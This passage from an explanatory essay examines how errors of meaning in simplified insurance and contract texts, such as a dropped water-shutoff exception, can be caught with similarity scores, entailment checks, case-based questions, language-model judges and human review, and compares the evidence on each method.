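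If the more favourable version governed, no one would have to prove what they had read. This would be the fairest rule for customers and the most expensive for insurers, since one careless sentence would extend the cover of everyone with the policy. Many insurers would probably stop publishing simple versions, copy the policy's wording into them, or deliberately make them stricter than the policy. The rule would work best for a short, fixed document that a lawyer can check once, such as a one-page summary of a standard policy, and poorly for a chatbot that answers thousands of people a day.

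None of the three rules helps a customer who never claims because the simple version makes the terms look stricter than they are. Legislators could reduce the harm by extending the deadline for claims when the insurer's simple version had put the customer off, much as Cauble proposes for taxpayers. They could also require an insurer that finds such a mistake to write to everyone who received the faulty version in time for them to claim.

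## Can a change of meaning be caught before it reaches the reader?

Compensation comes too late for readers who never find out that a simplified version misled them. An insurer can check a leaflet before publishing it, and a chatbot company can build some of the same checks into its product. The invented home insurance clause makes a good test of them:

> The insurer shall pay for loss from escape of water, save where the dwelling was Unoccupied for more than 30 consecutive days, unless the water was shut off at the mains throughout, provided that notice is given within 14 days of discovery.

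The 20-word version ("We pay for water damage if your home has not been empty for a month. Tell us within 14 days.") has so many faults that most checks would find one. This longer version has only one serious fault:

> We will pay for loss caused by water escaping from pipes, tanks or appliances in the home. If nobody has slept in the home with permission for more than 30 nights in a row, we will not pay. You must tell us within 14 days of finding the leak. If you do not, we will not pay.

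It leaves out the exception for homes where the water was off, so the family that turned off its water and went away for 40 nights would again have to pay for its own floor.

### Similarity scores

The cheapest checks compare two texts and return a number. One of the best known, BERTScore, uses a small language model called BERT to turn each word into a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then works in three steps:

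1. It finds the closest match in the original for each word of the simplified version. The average closeness, called precision, falls when the simplified version adds something.
2. It finds the closest match in the simplified version for each word of the original. This average, called recall, falls when the simplified version leaves something out.
3. It combines the two: score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

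The missing exception takes up 10 of the clause's 42 words. Suppose precision is 0.90 and the other 32 words also have an average similarity of 0.90. The 10 missing words still partly match other words, because "the" and "water" appear elsewhere and BERT's similarity scores for two words are rarely close to zero. If the missing words average 0.60, recall is (32 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.60) ÷ 42 = 0.83, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.86. A harmless change of wording could lower the score as much.

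Beauchemin and colleagues compared BERTScore and six other measures with the law students' ratings of simplified Quebec insurance forms. They also trained their own measure, JUDGEBERT, on about 180 of the rated passages and tested all the measures on about 90 others. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a measure rises and falls exactly with the students' ratings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Correlation with students | Typical error on a ten-point scale | Passages rated higher than the students rated them |
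|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 3.6 | 82% |
| LENS | 0.38 | 2.6 | 30% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 3.5 | 82% |
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0% |

Rating a text too high is the dangerous mistake, because a bad version then passes the check. JUDGEBERT's zero in the last column apparently means that it never rated a passage too high in ten training runs. That is hard to believe, because a measure trained to come close to the students' average scores should rate some passages too high and others too low.

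The researchers also ran two sanity checks, which required a metric to score two identical sentences at least 99 percent and two unrelated ones at most 1 percent. For the unrelated pairs, they matched sentences from Quebec's car insurance act with sentences from its road safety code, which uses similar vocabulary. BERTScore always passed the first check and failed the second. JUDGEBERT failed both until the researchers added 594 artificial pairs of identical or unrelated sentences to its training data, and then it passed both every time.

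Its correlation also rose to 0.97, but that number is misleading because the test set now included artificial pairs, which are easy to score. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same set without any extra training. Passing the sanity checks is also little help with the insurance clause, since a version without its exception is neither identical to the original nor unrelated to it. A more useful third check would be to delete one condition from an otherwise identical copy and see whether the score falls sharply.

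JUDGEBERT is a promising experiment, but an insurer could not rely on it. It has 112 million parameters but learned from fewer than 200 human ratings, all of insurance forms in French. It also learned to predict the average rating of five students who disagreed about what counts as accurate. The comparison with other measures probably makes it look better than it is, because most of them were built for English.

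BERTScore gave a similar result on German news texts. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.48 between its scores and human ratings of meaning. The average rating from three small language models correlated more strongly, at 0.77. But the models gave scores between 40 and 100 to one group of texts that people scored below 20 out of 100 overall, so a check that mostly agrees with people can still let the worst texts through.

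### Entailment checks

A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. An entailment check uses a model to judge whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a version for lawyers comparing a contract with a template. A model splits the template into key concepts and tests whether the contract entails each one. It then repeats the test in the opposite direction to find what the contract adds.

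Testing whether the original entails each sentence of the simplified version should find additions and distortions. The reverse test, whether the simplified version entails each claim in the original, should find omissions.

In strict logic, the first test catches the error in the faulty insurance text. "We will not pay" after 30 nights does not follow from the clause, because the insurer has to pay if the water was off. But a slightly different wording would pass this test: "If someone slept in the home at least once every 30 nights, we will pay." That is true if notice was given in time, but most readers would still conclude that nobody else gets paid. Only the second test finds the gap, because nothing in the new version supports the claim that the insurer pays after a longer absence with the water off. The second test works only if the program has split the clause correctly. If the program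 lists "the water was shut off" as a separate fact, it loses the exception.

Existing entailment models are far from reliable. *Privacy Washing* (2026) reports that models trained on everyday sentences score above 90 percent on general tests, but one such model scored 66 percent on a 2023 test about statutes. *ContractNLI* (2021), which pairs contracts with statements to check, reports that accuracy fell when a contract stated a general rule and then added exceptions. The exception may also be in a different clause from the rule, as Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *RagHarnessDebugger*, so checking one clause at a time can miss it.

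A model can make different mistakes while its overall score stays the same. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), the small model Qwen-3.5-4B got 68 of 90 answers about contracts right under each of two test conditions. Nine of its answers changed between the conditions, including four corrections and four new mistakes. An insurer that adjusted its checking program and saw the same score could be missing different exceptions than before.

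Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measured how well a fact-by-fact entailment check finds omissions. They took 80 meeting summaries and made a copy of each with one fact removed, such as a qualification or a quantity. Given one complete summary and one with an omission, the check would rate the incomplete one as more suspicious about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

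Their own method alters the original text instead. For the insurance clause, a program might change "shut off at the mains" to "drained by a plumber" and measure how much less probable a language model finds the same simplified version:

change = average log-probability given the original − average log-probability given the altered original

The change should be large if the simplified version mentions the mains and close to zero if it leaves out the exception. With several alterations per fact, the method scored 76 to 83 percent on the same scale, depending on the model. But it also reacted when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. After they subtracted that effect, the basic version of the method scored only about 60 percent. This sensitivity to rewording is a serious weakness for checking simplified texts, which are supposed to use different words from their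 sources.

### Questions with known answers

Asking the same questions about the original and the simplified text can reveal a change of meaning without comparing their wording. If the answers differ, so does the meaning. For a contract, the questions should describe cases, because people use contracts to find out what applies in a particular case. In the table, the customer reports the damage the next day unless otherwise stated.

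| Case | Binding clause | 20-word version | Version without the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away 20 nights, water on, a pipe bursts | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Away 40 nights, water on, a pipe bursts | Does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Away 40 nights, water off, the tank splits | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Away 40 nights, water on, but a neighbour slept there with permission halfway through | Pays | Unclear | Pays |
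| At home, reports a leak 20 days after finding it | Does not pay | Probably pays | Does not pay |
| Rain comes through the roof | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| The bath overflows | Pays | Pays | Unclear |

Only the third case exposes the missing exception, and a tester might easily not think of that case. The outcome depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether water escaped from the plumbing, whether the home was Unoccupied for more than 30 days, whether the water was off throughout, and whether the customer gave notice in time. These facts combine in 16 ways, and the faulty version gives the wrong answer for only one of them. Five combinations picked at random would include that one 31 percent of the time.

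Testing all 16 combinations is easy, but ten such facts would produce 1,024. It is quicker to write, for each condition, two cases that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. The second and third cases in the table are nearly such a pair. Whoever writes the cases has to work from the binding text, because cases based on the simplified version would never mention the mains.

In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat had people answer 180 multiple-choice questions about 60 short news passages. Readers could choose "unanswerable" to report a gap instead of guessing. One original passage describes drones that fly around an area, look at every surface and report back. A simplified version leaves out the reporting, so readers could not say what the drones do after looking. Even with the best of the specialised systems, which are now old, people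 marked at least 14 percent of the questions unanswerable. The questions covered only part of each passage, so a perfect score would not have proved that nothing was missing.

Programs can also write and answer the questions, but the results so far are poor for legal texts. Scores from QuestEval, one such program, had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the Quebec students' ratings, though it was at a disadvantage because it applied an English question-answering model to French.

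*InfoLossQA* (2024) makes better use of the idea by looking for questions that the original answers but the simple text answers only vaguely or not at all. These questions and their answers could appear beside a simplified policy. The answer to "Does it matter whether I turn off the water?" would give the family the missing information, if the program generated that question.

### Language models as judges

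A simple check is to ask a language model whether a simplified version has changed anything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested how well models make such comparisons between contracts. They used a language model to create more than 7,500 altered contracts containing planted faults. The faults fell into ten types, including removed terms, inconsistent definitions and broken cross-references, and each conflicted with either another part of the contract or a law. In one test, four models received both the original and the altered contract and had to answer yes or no to whether there was a discrepancy.

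Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the paper's main measure. In one group of commercial contracts, it flagged 96 percent of those with omissions, but only half of its flags were right, and its overall accuracy was 50 percent. This implies that it also flagged about 95 percent of the contracts without a fault, so its flags did little to distinguish faulty contracts from sound ones.

By contrast, when a missing term put a confidentiality agreement in conflict with a law, Llama 3.3 detected the problem only about 15 percent of the time. Some results were well below chance, so the test itself may be part of the reason. A word-by-word comparison of the two contracts should have found every change, but it would be no use for simplified texts, in which almost every word differs.

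All four models are now old. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a model for Japanese law, used a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, as a reference. Given one contract clause at a time, Opus listed the risks for the client and covered 48 percent of the points in checklists based on official commentary. It graded its own answers, so the real figure may be lower. Reviewing a clause with no second text to compare it with is harder than checking a simplified version, but the result is still a reason not to trust even a strong model to think of everything that is missing. The researchers also trained their smaller model to spot planted one-sided terms, but the skill did not carry over to the commentary-based checklists. High scores on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model finds real ones.

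#### Finding what is not there

The most careful study of omissions comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that compare a doctor's notes with the transcript of the consultation. They copied correct notes and introduced a single error into each copy by removing, adding or altering a fact. Across eight ways of asking, the models rated the flawed copy below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent when one was missing.

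Their explanation is that an omission, unlike a wrong statement, leaves a model nothing to point to. The same weakness appears outside medicine. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of *AbsenceBench* (2025), models comparing an original with an edited copy side by side found insertions reliably but were far worse at finding deletions.

Better wording, asking eight times and automatic tuning of the prompt did not make the judges usable. It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. For the insurance clause, this means asking "What happens if the water was off at the mains throughout?" instead of "Is anything missing?" One version of the method found 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the correct ones. Another found 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent.

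Suppose an insurer simplifies 1,000 passages and 100 of them lack a condition. If the rates were the same, the first version would find 25 of these and raise 24 false alarms. The second would find 37 and raise 56 false alarms. Either would be worth running, but without further checks most of the faulty passages would reach customers.

Both methods failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Simplified policies could easily have the same problem. If the leaflet also contained a tip to turn off the water before a long trip, a judge might conclude that the leaflet covered the exception, although the tip does not tell customers that their insurance depends on turning the water off.

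A second model may not find what the first one missed. If one check finds 37 percent of omissions and another finds 30 percent, and their failures are unrelated, together they find 56 percent (1 − 0.63 × 0.70). But Dechtiar and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge tends to miss the same errors as a model from the same family, in which case the second check adds much less. Letting the program correct what it finds can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as sometimes happened in their system for answering questions about contracts. Redesigning the system cut how often this happened from 5.3 to 0.9 percent on one set of contracts.

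### Lawyers, editors and readers

A lawyer who reviews the faulty insurance text knows that "Unoccupied" has a definition, that the last condition is ambiguous, and that exceptions often decide claims. But reading a fluent draft for problems is unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They did about as well on omissions as on false statements, so people, unlike the models, do not seem to find omissions harder to catch. A lawyer would probably do better to mark every condition in the binding text and then look for each one in the draft.

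Software can shorten this search. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a program to recognise which sentences in a patient's record usually matter, using hospital summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. The program then listed important sentences that an AI summary did not cover. Two doctors reviewed its suggestions for 25 hospital stays, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on language models throughout. An insurer could try something similar with its records of past claims and complaints, which show which conditions customers have disputed. These records would be least useful for catching understated cover, which seldom leads to a complaint.

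Editors of machine drafts catch different mistakes, such as an awkward phrase, an unexplained term or a deadline that should come first. An editor without legal training could fix all of these in the faulty insurance text and still publish it without the exception, since nothing in the draft shows that one is missing.

Test readers would not notice the gap either, but their answers can reveal it. If a lawyer knows that the family with the water off gets paid and most test readers answer that it does not, the text is faulty. Their answers can also reveal wording that is accurate but easy to misunderstand. Some might take "off at the mains" to mean the tap under the kitchen sink, a mistake a lawyer probably would not think of.

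When expert ratings are averaged, simplicity can make up for lost content, as it could with Google's error weights. This happened in a competition to simplify medical abstracts, described in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The organisers first paid for four human-written versions of each abstract, so that programs could score the entries by comparison. The scores agreed poorly with expert judgments, so the next year the organisers spent the money on more experts instead. The experts rated each entry from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness, simplicity and brevity, and the organisers averaged the four ratings. The winning entry scored 81 for completeness, the fourth lowest of 19. The entry with the highest scores for accuracy and completeness, 98 and 95, finished near the middle because it was hard to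 read. For a contract, it would be safer to reject any version that loses a condition and compare only the rest for simplicity.

The cost per reader of checking a text depends mainly on how many people share it. Beauchemin and colleagues budgeted $5,000 for the five students, which comes to about $17 a passage, or $3.40 a judgment. At the study's limit of five minutes a passage, a lawyer charging $300 an hour would need a little over eight hours to check a policy of 100 passages, at a cost of about $2,500. An insurer with 50,000 policies would pay 5 cents a customer, while a tenant who wanted the same check on one lease would have to pay the whole amount. Judging by the trial of legal stories, testing the policy on readers would cost the insurer about another $2,500.

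### Showing readers the original

An issuer can also help readers check the text themselves by printing the binding clause beside the simplified version or linking each sentence to its source. For the same reason, Ondov and colleagues required entrants in their competition to rewrite abstracts one sentence at a time. Entrants could split or drop a sentence but not merge two, so that readers could trace every plain sentence to one original.

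Sentence links would do little for the insurance clause, because it is one sentence. All four sentences of the faulty version would link to it, so the clause would look fully covered. A link from each condition would work better, with any unlinked part of the clause highlighted on the page. The words "unless the water was shut off at the mains throughout" would then stand out, even to a customer who was not looking for them.

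Keeping a term of art and explaining it protects readers from a misleading synonym. Medical writers do the same with words like "duodenum", which has no everyday equivalent. But a program has to recognise which terms need explaining. The best entry in the competition scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect, for finding the terms that lay readers would not understand. The two experts who marked the terms did not agree closely with each other, at 0.52. Legal terms are likely to be harder to find, because the dangerous ones often look familiar, and few people would mark a word like "unoccupied" as difficult.

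There is little direct evidence on whether readers use such links. Ondov and colleagues measured the quality of the texts, not what readers did with them. Related evidence is discouraging. Almost no software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and Moffatt relied on the Air Canada chatbot's answer although it linked to the correct policy. People in the middle of a dispute have more reason to check the original, but by then it may be too late to do what it required, such as turning off the water.

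A specific warning is more likely to help. "This summary may contain errors" applies equally to every sentence, while "Different rules apply if you turned off the water; see clause 4" directs the affected readers to the clause they should check. Zimina-Poirot and colleagues ask whether readers will be able to distinguish text that a human reviser has approved from text that only an AI has processed. Labels could make this clear, but they might also discourage readers from opening the original.

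Nobody reviews a version that a chatbot writes for a single reader. But that reader can use the method that worked best for medical notes and ask the chatbot to list every condition and exception in the clause, quoting the original words for each, before asking for an explanation. The list may be incomplete, but a few quoted phrases are much easier to read than the policy. If one of them is "unless the water was shut off at the mains throughout", the family knows what to ask the insurer.
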